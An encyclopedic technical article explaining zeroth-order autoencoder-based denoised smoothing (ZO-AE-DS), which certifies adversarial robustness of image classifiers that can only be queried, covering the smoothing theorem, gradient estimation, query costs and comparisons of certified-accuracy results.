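# Zeroth-order denoised smoothing (ZO-AE-DS): certified robustness for classifiers that can only be queried

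## Certified robustness and the problem of a hidden classifier

Zeroth-order autoencoder-based denoised smoothing (ZO-AE-DS) protects an image classifier against adversarial examples when the defender can only query the classifier. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. The defender can send images to the classifier and read the class scores, but cannot see its weights or compute gradients from them. *How to Robustify Black-Box ML Models?* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method. It passes each image through a trained denoiser and then an autoencoder, a network that compresses the image to a short code and rebuilds it, before the image reaches the hidden classifier. Each prediction can then carry a certificate, which is a distance within which no change to the image can alter the prediction, up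 to a small chance of statistical error.

An attacker can usually make a neural network misclassify a photograph it had classified correctly by making a change too small for the human eye to see (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, 2019). Many defences are empirical. The most successful of these, adversarial training, generates adversarial examples during training and adds them to the training set. If the resulting network withstands a particular attack, a different attack may still succeed. Stronger attacks later broke many empirical defences, and *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) still describes robustness to small perturbations as largely unsolved and many evaluations of defences as lacking rigour.

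A certified defence proves that the prediction for a given image stays the same within a region, usually a ball around the image. The proof also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. Li, Xie and Li (2020) stress this advantage over testing with known attacks in *SoK*, a survey of certified methods. The proof guarantees nothing outside the region, which is small.

Distance here means ℓ2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, with values scaled to the range 0 to 1. A distance of 1.0 is enough to change one value by the full 255 brightness steps, or a thousand values by 8 steps each. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes, an attacker who spreads a distance of 0.25 evenly over an image's 3,072 values changes each by about one step.

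### Randomized smoothing

The certificates of ZO-AE-DS come from randomized smoothing, which turns any classifier f into a smoothed classifier g. The prediction g(x) is the class that f returns most often for noisy copies of x:

g(x) = the class c with the highest P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

The noise is Gaussian and independent for every pixel value, and its standard deviation σ is the noise level. For a neural network nobody can compute these probabilities exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling:

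1. Make a small batch of noisy copies of the image (100 in their experiments), run them through f and note the most frequent class, A.
2. Make a fresh and much larger batch of n noisy copies and count how many of them f assigns to A. The second batch has to be new, because the votes that picked the winner would flatter it.
3. From the count, compute a lower confidence bound on p_A, the true probability that f returns A under noise. The bound is wrong with probability at most α, typically 0.001.
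4. If the bound is above one half, return A together with a certified radius. Otherwise abstain.

The radius is

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where p_B is an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up class and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. In practice one sets p_B = 1 − p_A, as though all the remaining votes went to a single rival. The formula then shrinks to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

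If σ = 0.25 and the classifier labels 9,100 of 10,000 noisy copies "cat", the lower bound on p_A is about 0.90. Since Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28, the certified radius is about 0.32. Even a modest increase in the radius, to 0.50, requires much more agreement, because the classifier must then return "cat" with probability 0.977.

The proof is short enough to sketch. An attacker who moves the image by δ also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The old and the new cloud overlap, so a class with a large majority in the old one cannot lose all of it at once. Cohen and colleagues work out which f would lose the most. It is a classifier whose boundary is a flat plane at right angles to δ, so that the shift carries the cloud straight across. For this f, the probability of class A after the shift is

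Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ),

and it stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). In the example with p_A = 0.90, a shift of 0.2 could cut the share of "cat" to 0.68 at worst, and at 0.32 the vote is tied. Every other classifier with the same p_A does at least as well. The result is also tight, in that nobody can prove a larger radius from the class probabilities alone.

The proof holds for any f, regardless of its architecture, weights or training. Counting votes takes only queries, so a hidden classifier is in principle no harder to certify than an open model. The main difficulty is making p_A large.

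Sampling also limits the radius that can be certified. If the classifier assigns all n noisy copies to the same class, the best lower bound on p_A is α^(1/n). For n = 10,000 and α = 0.001, this bound is 0.9993, which gives a certified radius of about 0.80 at σ = 0.25. Even a classifier that gave the same answer for every possible image, and so had an infinite true radius, would be certified only to about 0.80. Ten times as many samples raise this maximum only to about 0.95. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 samples per image, which took 15 seconds on one graphics card for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for one from ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

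More noise raises the largest radius that can be certified but lowers accuracy. The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius larger than a given r. At σ = 0.25, the ImageNet classifier of Cohen and colleagues was right on 67% of unattacked images and had a certified accuracy of 49% at r = 0.5. At σ = 1.00, it was right on 44% of unattacked images and had a certified accuracy of 12% at r = 3.0, a radius that could not be certified for any image at σ = 0.25.

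The theorem assumes that the computer does exact arithmetic and samples truly Gaussian noise. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives a simple case in which the standard procedure certifies a radius of 1.26 although an adversarial example exists at distance 0.8. The paper's repaired procedure is about as fast on images with quantized pixel values and gives very similar certificates for the classifiers tested, so the flaw probably matters little for published accuracies. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) shows that tampering with the random number generator can produce falsely large radii.

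### Why an ordinary classifier needs a denoiser

The procedure abstains if f's predictions vary too much under noise, and the certificate is worthless if f mostly predicts a wrong class. Both happen with classifiers trained on clean images, because their training sets contain nothing like the noisy inputs. Noise at σ = 0.25 typically changes each pixel value by about 64 of the 255 brightness steps, and a noisy CIFAR-10 image is at a distance of about 14 from the original, far outside any radius one hopes to certify. Cohen and colleagues avoid the problem by training f on noisy images from the start, which is possible only if one can train f.

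Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Smoothing*, studied classifiers that cannot be retrained. When they applied randomized smoothing directly to a ResNet-110, a 110-layer network, trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, they could certify only 7% of test images at r = 0.25. *Denoised smoothing*, Salman's account of the same work for a wider audience, gives 3% at r = 0.5 and zero at r = 0.75. On ImageNet, the figures for a standard network were 32% at r = 0.25 and 4% at r = 0.5.

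Denoised smoothing leaves the classifier f unchanged and puts a trained denoiser D in front of it. D cleans each noisy copy, f classifies the cleaned image, and the vote proceeds as before. Since the theorem holds for any base classifier, it also holds for the composite f(D(x)). Adding the denoiser raises certified accuracy at r = 0.25 from 7% of the test images to roughly half.

The certificate applies to this whole system of noise, denoiser, classifier and vote. The original classifier is unchanged, so anyone who can bypass the denoiser and send it images directly can fool it as easily as before.

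The guarantee for the whole system does not depend on secrecy. "Black-box" describes what the defender can do and does not limit the attacker. Li and colleagues describe the standard threat model for certified defences as one in which the attacker knows the architecture and every parameter. The certified radius R holds against this attacker because the proof covers all changes δ smaller than R, however the attacker finds them. The attacker can still use a change just short of R to bring the vote close to even. A system that predicts from a limited number of samples will then often abstain, though it will rarely return a wrong class.

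How well the system does depends on how one trains D. Salman and colleagues use two losses. The first is the ordinary reconstruction loss of image denoising, the mean squared error between the denoised image and the clean one:

L_rec(θ) = E ‖D_θ(x + ε) − x‖²

Here θ stands for the denoiser's parameters, and E for the average over training images and noise. The second is the stability loss, the cross-entropy between the classifier's output on the denoised image and its output on the clean image:

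L_stab(θ) = E CE(f(D_θ(x + ε)), f(x))

The stability loss is small when the classifier gives the denoised image the same class as the clean one, and it needs no human labels because its target is the classifier's own output, f(x). A denoiser can have a low reconstruction loss but a high stability loss if it brings the average pixel very close to the original but smears the one detail that determines the classification. Salman and colleagues tried training with each loss alone, and also with the reconstruction loss followed by fine-tuning with the stability loss.

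Gradient descent needs the derivative of the loss with respect to θ. For the reconstruction loss this involves only the denoiser, which the defender owns. For the stability loss, write z = D_θ(x + ε) for the denoised image. The chain rule then gives, for each training example, a product of three factors:

(change of z with θ) × (change of f with z) × (change of the cross-entropy with f).

The defender can compute the first and last factors. The middle factor describes how the classifier's scores respond to a small change in each input value. Someone with white-box access (the weights, and hence exact gradients) can compute it with a single backward pass through the network. A defender limited to queries can calculate the stability loss by sending the clean and denoised images to the classifier and comparing the scores, but cannot compute its gradient directly.

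### Surrogate models and the case for queries alone

One solution is to train the denoiser with only the reconstruction loss, which does not involve f. Salman and colleagues also wanted the benefit of the stability loss, so they took the missing gradients from surrogate models, classifiers with known weights that stand in for the hidden one during training. They used up to 14 surrogates to keep the denoiser from overfitting to any single network. After training, they attached the denoiser to the hidden classifier. The approach works to the extent that the hidden classifier, like the surrogates, classifies denoised images as it would clean ones.

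Salman and colleagues also tried their method on four commercial vision services, which they could only query, and obtained certified predictions from them. They used only 100 images and 100 noisy copies of each, probably because of the cost. That came to about 10,000 noisy queries per service, as many as they used to certify a single image in their main experiments. With 100 votes at σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, the certified radius can't exceed about 0.375 even if the votes are unanimous, and a percentage measured on 100 images can easily be off by ten points. The trial is therefore good evidence that one can certify a paid service from outside, but weak evidence of how robust the result is.

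Zhang and colleagues object that using a surrogate requires some of the knowledge about the classifier that was supposed to stay hidden. To choose a suitable surrogate, the defender must know what type of model the target is and what task it performs. In medicine, for example, a defender without the relevant expertise may not know how to choose a surrogate for a diagnostic system. The defender could try to reconstruct the hidden model from its answers, but this takes a very large number of queries even for a task as simple as recognizing handwritten digits. The objection is weaker for a service that labels everyday photographs, since its task is known and public networks for it are plentiful, than for specialized tasks with few comparable models.

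Zhang and colleagues mention model inversion attacks, which use a model's details to recover parts of its training data, as one reason for owners to keep a model closed. They add that retraining every model for robustness would be impractical in fields such as neuroimaging, where many trained models already exist. They therefore define a task called black-box defence, which is to turn a classifier f into a robust system using only inputs and the outputs that f returns for them. This rules out adversarial training, which changes the weights of f. They can still place a component in front of f, and they chose the denoiser of denoised smoothing, together with its stability loss. They must then use only the outputs of f to obtain the middle factor of the chain rule, which is how f responds to changes in each input value (3,072 values for CIFAR-10).

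## How the denoiser is trained from queries alone

A defender can measure how the classifier responds to a small change in its input by querying it before and after the change. If a pixel value goes up by 0.005 and the loss goes up by 0.001, the derivative of the loss with respect to that value is about 0.2. Zeroth-order (ZO) optimization trains with gradients estimated from such differences in function values. First-order (FO) optimization, the usual way to train a neural network, uses exact gradients.

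It is convenient to take the last two factors of the chain rule together. For one training image x, with z again the denoised image, define

h(z) = CE(f(z), f(x)).

This is the stability loss as a function of the 3,072 values in z. Each evaluation of h costs one query, since the defender already has f(x) on record. The gradient for the denoiser's parameters θ is then

∇_θ L_stab = (∂z/∂θ)ᵀ ∇h(z).

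Backpropagation through the denoiser supplies the first factor, so only ∇h(z), a vector of 3,072 slopes, has to come from queries.

### Random directions or one coordinate at a time

The random-direction estimate (RGE) moves z by a small step μ in q random directions u₁, …, u_q, each drawn uniformly from the unit sphere:

ĝ = (1/q) Σᵢ d · [h(z + μuᵢ) − h(z)]/μ · uᵢ, with i running from 1 to q.

The quotient is the slope of h along uᵢ, and multiplying it by uᵢ gives a vector. The factor d, the number of coordinates, is needed because a random direction captures on average only 1/d of the gradient's squared length. Liu and Chen, in *Zeroth-Order Optimization and Its Application to Adversarial Machine Learning*, count q + 1 queries for this estimate, one for each direction and one for the starting point. The defender can choose q freely.

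The coordinate-wise estimate (CGE) changes each coordinate once:

ĝ = Σᵢ [h(z + μeᵢ) − h(z)]/μ · eᵢ, with i running from 1 to d,

where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. It involves no randomness, but it needs d perturbed queries.

Both estimates have a finite-difference error, because h curves a little over the step μ. For the coordinate-wise estimate, Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*, bound the total error by

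√d · Lμ/2 + 2√d · ε/μ.

Here L limits how quickly the slope of h can change, and ε is the largest error in any value of h, for example from rounding. A smaller step μ reduces the first term but increases the second, so μ should be small but not tiny. Zhang and colleagues use μ = 0.005.

### Why the direct version is noisy

The most direct approach, which Zhang and colleagues call ZO-DS, keeps the design of denoised smoothing and replaces ∇h(z) with a random-direction estimate. The trouble is the sampling noise, and a short calculation gives its size. Suppose h is linear near z, with gradient g. A step along u then changes h by exactly μ(g·u), and the estimate from a single direction is d(g·u)u. Its average over all directions is g, since uuᵀ averages to I/d. Its squared length is d²(g·u)², which averages to d‖g‖². Subtracting ‖g‖² leaves a variance of (d − 1)‖g‖², and averaging over q independent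 directions divides this by q:

E‖ĝ − g‖² = ((d − 1)/q) ‖g‖².

For a CIFAR-10 image and q = 192, the ratio is 3,071/192, or about 16. The error is typically four times as long as the gradient, and the estimate points about 76 degrees away from the true direction, compared with about 90 degrees for a random vector.

The step size μ does not appear in the formula, so a smaller step cannot reduce the noise. *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point for general smooth functions. Removing the finite-difference error altogether does not help either. *On the Optimal Construction of Unbiased Gradient Estimators for Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Ma and Huang, 2025) builds estimators without this error from function values alone, but their variance bound still contains the term (d − 1)‖g‖². The noise comes from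 sampling too few directions, so the only ways to reduce it are to sample more directions or work in fewer dimensions.

A denoiser can be trained with noisy gradients because the estimate is right on average and some of the noise cancels over the images in a batch. But the optimizer has to take smaller steps. Zhang and colleagues lowered the initial learning rate of ZO-DS from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ to keep training stable, and the denoiser was still far worse than one trained with exact gradients.

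The coordinate-wise estimate would remove the sampling noise, but it would take 3,072 perturbed queries per image in every pass through the training data. Larger images need many more. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) calculated in *ZOO*, an early query-based attack, that one full gradient for a 299 × 299 colour image takes 536,406 queries, two per pixel value. They avoided this by updating a small batch of pixels at a time, which an attacker can do because the attack optimizes the pixels themselves. A defender training a denoiser needs the slopes for the whole image at once, since every parameter of the denoiser affects many pixels.

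### Estimating the gradient on a short code

Zhang and colleagues reduce the number of dimensions with the autoencoder that sits between the denoiser and the classifier. Its encoder, Enc, produces a code of d_z = 192 numbers, and its decoder, Dec, turns the code back into an image of 3,072 values. (The published equations swap the symbols for encoder and decoder in places, so the names Enc and Dec are safer.) From here on, z stands for the code:

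z = Enc(D_θ(x + ε)).

The decoder belongs to the defender, who knows all its weights. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless count it as part of the black box. The new black box takes a code and returns class scores, F(z) = f(Dec(z)), and the loss to differentiate is now

H(z) = CE(F(z), f(x)),

a function of 192 numbers instead of 3,072.

Treating the known decoder as unknown saves queries. By the chain rule, the gradient of H is Jᵀ∇h, where J is the 3,072 × 192 matrix of the decoder's derivatives and ∇h is the gradient on the rebuilt image. The defender could estimate all 3,072 entries of ∇h and multiply by the known Jᵀ, but training the encoder and denoiser requires only the 192 entries of Jᵀ∇h. The defender can estimate each of these with a single query by changing one number of the code, decoding, and measuring how the scores change. Slopes in directions the decoder cannot produce don't affect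 training, so the defender doesn't need to estimate them.

The table compares the options for a CIFAR-10 image, assuming that the loss is locally linear.

| Gradient taken on | Estimate | Perturbed queries | Variance ÷ squared gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image (3,072 values) | Random directions | 192 | 16 |
| Image (3,072 values) | Coordinate-wise | 3,072 | 0 |
| Code (192 values) | Random directions | 192 | 1 |
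| Code (192 values) | Coordinate-wise | 192 | 0 |

With random directions on the code, the error is about as long as the gradient, and the estimate is off by about 45 degrees. The coordinate-wise estimate uses the same 192 queries and has no sampling variance. Random directions do worse because they overlap, measuring some parts of the space several times and others hardly at all. Berahas and colleagues note that any set of d mutually perpendicular directions works equally well, since it gives a rotated version of the coordinate-wise estimate. In their simulation with a linear function of 32 variables, even 128 random directions brought the error below half the gradient's length only about half the time.

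*DeepZero* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also compared the two estimates by training small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, giving each estimate as many queries as the network had parameters. Training with the coordinate-wise estimate came close to the accuracy of exact gradients, while random directions fell well short. The paper then trained a black-box defence without an autoencoder.

The only error left in the coordinate-wise estimate is the finite-difference error. With 192 coordinates and μ = 0.005, the first term of the bound by Berahas and colleagues is about 0.035L and the second is about 5,500ε. The method therefore needs precise scores, because an error of 0.0001 in each loss value could distort the gradient by as much as 0.55.

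The drawback of this saving is that every image must pass through a code of 192 numbers, a sixteenth of the original count, before it reaches the classifier, and any detail the code does not hold is lost. The defender also cannot tune the decoder to the classifier, because updating the decoder's weights with the stability loss would require the gradient with respect to the rebuilt image, which again has 3,072 entries.

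The idea came from research on attacks. *AutoZOOM* (Tu, Ting and colleagues, 2018) found adversarial examples for hidden classifiers by searching over short codes, which a decoder turned into full-size changes to the image. The autoencoder was trained beforehand on other images, which took no queries. AutoZOOM needed at least 93% fewer queries than ZOO on average, although part of the reduction came from using random directions instead of coordinates. Sijia Liu and Jinfeng Yi, who co-wrote *AutoZOOM*, later worked on ZO-AE-DS.

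The defence needs a better autoencoder than the attack. AutoZOOM decodes only the change and adds it to an intact image, so a crude decoder does little harm, and even simply enlarging a small image worked fairly well. ZO-AE-DS compresses and reconstructs the whole image. The attack can also use much rougher gradient estimates, because it only has to find one image that fools the classifier, while a denoiser has to work on images outside its training set. AutoZOOM starts with a single random direction per step.

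### One training step

For one training image x, a step with the coordinate-wise estimate goes as follows:

1. Look up the classifier's scores for the clean image, f(x). One query per image is enough for the whole of training.
2. Add Gaussian noise to get x + ε.
3. Run the denoiser to get D_θ(x + ε).
4. Encode the result to get the code z.
5. Decode z, send the rebuilt image to the classifier and compute H(z) from the scores.
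6. Add μ to the first number of the code, decode, query and compute the loss again. Do the same for each of the other 191 numbers, always starting from the original z.
7. Form the vector a, whose entries are aᵢ = [H(z + μeᵢ) − H(z)]/μ.
8. Treat a as a constant, compute the scalar product a·z, and backpropagate from it through the encoder and the denoiser.

The last step is a shortcut. Let θ now include the encoder's parameters as well as the denoiser's. For any one parameter θⱼ, the chain rule gives

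∂H/∂θⱼ = Σᵢ (∂H/∂zᵢ)(∂zᵢ/∂θⱼ) ≈ Σᵢ aᵢ (∂zᵢ/∂θⱼ).

Because the aᵢ are fixed numbers, they can move inside the derivative:

Σᵢ aᵢ (∂zᵢ/∂θⱼ) = ∂(Σᵢ aᵢzᵢ)/∂θⱼ = ∂(a·z)/∂θⱼ.

So the gradient of the stability loss is approximately the gradient of a·z, which needs only one ordinary backward pass. Without this scalar product, the defender would have to compute and store the derivative of every code number with respect to every parameter, or 96 million entries per image for half a million parameters. The value of a·z is not meaningful as a loss, but gradient descent on it moves each code number in the direction that reduces disagreement with f(x). If a₁ is positive, for example, raising z₁ would increase the disagreement, so gradient descent lowers z₁.

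The approximation sign is there only because a is an estimate. Holding a constant adds no further error, even though a would change if the parameters did, because the chain rule uses only the slope of H at the current code.

The full training objective is the reconstruction loss plus the stability loss weighted by γ. Zhang and colleagues write that the denoiser followed by the encoder replaces the denoiser in this objective. Taken literally, this would make the reconstruction loss compare a code of 192 numbers with an image of 3,072, so presumably the decoder rebuilds the image first. Either way, the gradient of the reconstruction loss is exact.

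### Two training stages

In the first stage the defender trains the autoencoder alone, on clean images, to minimize

E ‖Dec(Enc(x)) − x‖².

Training the decoder uses exact gradients and no queries to the classifier. It has to come first because the decoder stays fixed afterwards. An untrained decoder would send the classifier meaningless images, making the slopes in a useless.

The second stage trains the denoiser and encoder together, using the training step above, and keeps the decoder fixed. The encoder starts from its first-stage weights and the denoiser from scratch. On CIFAR-10, this stage lasts 600 epochs (passes through the training set), 200 with the Adam optimizer and 400 with plain stochastic gradient descent.

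Salman and colleagues pre-trained their denoiser on the reconstruction loss and then fine-tuned it. Zhang and colleagues tried this and got lower accuracy than with training from scratch. They think a pre-trained denoiser easily gets stuck in a poor local optimum, where small adjustments cannot improve it although much better settings exist. That is plausible, since such a denoiser has learned to restore pixels rather than to produce codes that preserve the classifier's answer. However, the pre-trained version was also fine-tuned for only 200 epochs, at a learning rate a hundred times lower than the starting rate for training from scratch. The shorter training and lower learning rate could explain part of the difference.

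### What the training costs and assumes

The following totals are a calculation from the published settings and do not appear in the paper. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. With 600 epochs and 192 perturbed queries per image, training takes

50,000 × 600 × 192 ≈ 5.8 billion queries.

The unperturbed codes add another 30 million queries. Zhang and colleagues report about 29 minutes per epoch on one Nvidia RTX A6000 graphics card, so 600 epochs take about 12 days. FO-DS, denoised smoothing with exact gradients, takes about 1 minute per epoch and would take 10 hours for the same number. Coordinate-wise estimates on the full image would need 16 times as many queries, about 92 billion. Using random directions with q = 192 does not reduce the number of queries.

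These times depend on running the "hidden" classifier on the defender's own graphics card, where it answered about 5,500 queries per second. At 100 queries per second, a remote service would take almost two years. At an assumed price of one dollar per thousand queries, it would also cost 5.8 million dollars. A shorter code would reduce the time and price proportionally, but even a tenth of these figures would be too much for most paid services. The method as published suits an owner who keeps the weights secret but lets the defender run the model freely, for instance as a sealed program on the defender's own hardware.

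The training step also needs class scores. If the classifier returned only its top label, a change of 0.005 in one code number would almost never alter the answer, and nearly every entry of *a* would be zero. Scores rounded to two decimals would cause much the same problem. Liu and Chen mention that attackers who see only labels have found ways to smooth the loss, but these require more queries, and ZO-AE-DS does not include them.

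The defender also needs training images from the right domain, though not their labels. An autoencoder trained on everyday photographs would probably discard the fine detail that matters in a brain scan. This slightly weakens the case against surrogate models, because a defender who knows too little about a medical system to choose a surrogate may also struggle to collect suitable images for it.

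Finally, the owner has to permit this kind of querying and leave the classifier unchanged while the denoiser is being trained. Query-based attackers also send thousands of nearly identical images, so a service that screens for such attacks might well block the defender.

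## Certified accuracy and the comparison with white-box denoised smoothing

With these queries, ZO-AE-DS turns a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 into a smoothed classifier that labels 72% of unattacked test images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 55% at r = 0.25. Zhang and colleagues compared this system with five others. The table gives certified accuracy in percent, and the r = 0 column is standard accuracy. RS is a classifier trained on noisy images. FO-AE-DS has the same parts as ZO-AE-DS but trains them with exact gradients. The last three systems use 192 perturbed queries per image in each epoch.

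| System | What the defender needs | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.50 | r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RS | Retraining the classifier | 76.44 | 60.64 | 41.19 | 21.11 |
| FO-DS | Weights | 71.80 | 51.74 | 30.22 | 11.87 |
| FO-AE-DS | Weights | 75.97 | 59.12 | 38.50 | 18.18 |
| ZO-DS, random directions | Queries | 44.81 | 19.16 | 5.06 | 0.30 |
| ZO-AE-DS, random directions | Queries | 63.13 | 45.69 | 27.84 | 10.89 |
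| ZO-AE-DS, coordinate-wise | Queries | 72.23 | 54.87 | 35.50 | 16.37 |

### What the autoencoder and the estimator contribute

At r = 0.25, adding the autoencoder while keeping random directions raises certified accuracy from 19% to 46%. Then switching to coordinate-wise estimates raises it to 55% with the same number of queries. About three quarters of the 36-point gain therefore comes from the autoencoder and the rest from the estimator. At the other radii, the autoencoder's share is between two thirds and three quarters.

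This division is only approximate, because the autoencoder also helps when the gradients are exact: FO-AE-DS beats FO-DS by 7 points at r = 0.25. Of the 27 points that come with the autoencoder, perhaps 7 are due to a better system and 20 to easier gradient estimation, though the two effects may not add up this way. The gain from the estimator also depends on the autoencoder, since 192 queries are enough to cover every coordinate only in the short code.

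With just 20 random directions on the code, ZO-AE-DS reached 30% certified accuracy at r = 0.25, compared with 19% for ZO-DS with 192 directions. Its standard accuracy was slightly lower, at 43% against 45%. Increasing the number of directions from 100 to 192 raised certified accuracy at r = 0.25 by only one percentage point for ZO-DS, compared with five for ZO-AE-DS.

Even with the autoencoder, estimating gradients lowers certified accuracy: coordinate-wise ZO-AE-DS is below FO-AE-DS, which uses exact gradients, by 3.7 points at r = 0, 4.3 at 0.25, 3.0 at 0.50 and 1.8 at 0.75. Without the autoencoder, the gap between exact and estimated gradients is 12 to 33 points.

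Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a different hidden classifier, VGG-16, an older network without the shortcut connections of a ResNet. The gap between FO-AE-DS and ZO-AE-DS was 1.8 points at r = 0 and less than half a point at the positive radii. The gap grew with a wider denoiser. At r = 0.25, FO-AE-DS improved from 54.7% to 57.5%, but ZO-AE-DS only from 54.3% to 54.9%. Training with exact gradients may benefit more from a larger denoiser. The published tables give one figure per setting and no spread over repeated training runs, so differences of a point or less are weak evidence that one method is better.

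### The noise level behind the figures

Zhang and colleagues state that the noise has variance σ² = 0.25, which would make the noise level σ = 0.5. The RS results suggest that it was really σ = 0.25. Cohen and colleagues had trained a network of the same design on the same data at both noise levels:

| RS on CIFAR-10 | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.50 | r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 76.44 | 60.64 | 41.19 | 21.11 |
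| Cohen and colleagues, σ = 0.25 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 25 |
| Cohen and colleagues, σ = 0.50 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 32 |

The first three columns match σ = 0.25 to within a point, while the standard accuracy is ten points too high for σ = 0.50. At r = 0.75 the result is four points below the older one, possibly because it used fewer votes. At σ = 0.25, an image with 10,000 votes reaches this radius only if at most 3 of them go to other classes, whereas about 100 may do so with the 100,000 votes that Cohen and colleagues used.

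If the certification code confused variance with standard deviation, so that the noise had σ = 0.25 but the radius formula used 0.5, every certified radius would be double its correct value. The RS accuracy at r = 0.50 would then be about 61%, the correct value for r = 0.25. The actual figure is 41%, so the error is probably only in the description.

Verma, Subramanyam and colleagues reran ZO-AE-DS in *Certified Zeroth-order Black-Box Defense with Robust UNet Denoiser* (2023). They also state σ² = 0.25, but they list separate, lower accuracies for σ = 0.5, which is the same noise level. The check against Cohen and colleagues covers only RS, but Zhang and colleagues describe a single noise setting for all their systems, so σ = 0.25 is the best guess for the others as well.

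### Does ZO-AE-DS beat the white-box method?

ZO-AE-DS scores higher than FO-DS at all four radii, by 0.4, 3.1, 5.3 and 4.5 points. The lead comes from the autoencoder, which Zhang and colleagues think acts as an extra smoothing step. Exact gradients still work better than estimated ones. FO-AE-DS, which has the same parts but uses exact gradients, beats ZO-AE-DS at every radius.

Training different parts of FO-AE-DS shows which ones matter. At r = 0.25, FO-DS had a certified accuracy of 51.7%. Adding the autoencoder and training only the denoiser raised this to 55.6%, and training the encoder as well raised it to 59.1%. Training the decoder too gave 58.1%, so on CIFAR-10 a defender loses almost nothing by keeping the decoder fixed, as ZO-AE-DS must.

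Zhang and colleagues point out that FO-AE-DS with all parts trained is denoised smoothing with a larger denoiser. A defender who has the weights could therefore use the larger network and outperform ZO-AE-DS. The FO-DS result is a comparison with a smaller denoiser.

The FO-DS figures also come from a rerun by Zhang and colleagues, and the original results in *Black-box Smoothing* are higher. The next table compares the two sets of results, with standard accuracy in parentheses. It also includes the original result for denoisers trained on surrogate models, which Zhang and colleagues omit from their comparison.

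| System | r = 0.25 | r = 0.50 | r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box denoiser, *Black-box Smoothing* | 56 (72) | 41 (62) | 28 (62) |
| FO-DS, rerun by Zhang and colleagues | 51.74 (71.80) | 30.22 (71.80) | 11.87 (71.80) |
| ZO-AE-DS, coordinate-wise | 54.87 (72.23) | 35.50 (72.23) | 16.37 (72.23) |
| Surrogate-trained denoiser, *Black-box Smoothing* | 45 (81) | 20 (68) | 15 (21) |

ZO-AE-DS beats the rerun but not the original white-box figures. The gaps of 5.5 points at r = 0.50 and nearly 12 at r = 0.75 overstate its disadvantage because Salman and colleagues picked the best noise level and denoiser for each radius, whereas ZO-AE-DS is a single system at one noise level. Their standard accuracy falls from 72% to 62% at the two larger radii, which suggests they used more noise there.

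The three systems are most comparable at r = 0.25, because all have a standard accuracy of about 72%. The original white-box denoiser has a certified accuracy of 56%, ZO-AE-DS 55% and the rerun of the white-box method 52%. Chance variation in the test images alone gives the ZO-AE-DS and rerun figures a standard error of about half a point each, assuming all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images were used. ZO-AE-DS therefore roughly equals the original white-box method at this radius, which is a good result for a defender who has no access to gradients. The claim that it beats the white-box method depends on the rerun, which scored four points below the original.

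Differences in training could easily produce a gap of this size. Zhang and colleagues say they used the best training setup that Salman and colleagues had provided for FO-DS. With ZO-AE-DS, the pre-trained denoiser reached a certified accuracy of only 59.7% at r = 0 and 42.6% at r = 0.25, about 12 points lower at each radius than the one trained from scratch. That difference is four times the lead of ZO-AE-DS over FO-DS at r = 0.25.

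### The comparison with surrogate models

For a defender without the classifier's weights, the practical alternative to ZO-AE-DS is a denoiser trained on surrogates. ZO-AE-DS's certified accuracy is higher at all three radii, by about 10, 15 and 1 percentage points. Choosing the best system for each radius favours the surrogate-trained denoisers here, which makes the lead more convincing. The narrow margin at r = 0.75 matters little in practice, because the surrogate-trained system chosen for that radius classifies only 21% of unattacked images correctly.

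At r = 0.25 the choice is less clear. The surrogate-trained system has a standard accuracy of 81%, nine points higher than ZO-AE-DS, so someone who cares mainly about ordinary images might prefer it. Training on surrogates also requires no queries to the hidden classifier, whereas ZO-AE-DS uses billions of queries to gain its extra ten points of certified accuracy.

### Larger images and the cost of compression

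Zhang and colleagues also tested the method on two ten-class datasets of larger images, which the autoencoder compresses more strongly than CIFAR-10 images. STL-10 contains photographs of 96 × 96 pixels, and the hidden classifier was a ResNet-18 with 76.6% accuracy before any defence. The autoencoder compressed each image's 27,648 pixel values into a code of 576 numbers, a ratio of 48 to 1. Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet with 38,472 training and 1,500 test images of 224 × 224 pixels. The autoencoder compressed the 150,528 values in each of these images into 1,152 numbers, a ratio of about 130 to 1.

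| Data and system | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.50 | r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10, FO-DS | 53.36 | 35.83 | 21.61 | 9.86 |
| STL-10, FO-AE-DS | 54.26 | 43.99 | 34.85 | 25.56 |
| STL-10, ZO-DS | 38.60 | 21.50 | 9.58 | 3.29 |
| STL-10, ZO-AE-DS | 45.67 | 35.78 | 26.70 | 17.91 |
| Restricted ImageNet, FO-DS | 89.33 | 81.67 | 68.87 | 49.80 |
| Restricted ImageNet, FO-AE-DS | 71.07 | 63.40 | 53.60 | 42.87 |
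| Restricted ImageNet, ZO-AE-DS | 63.60 | 52.80 | 43.13 | 32.73 |

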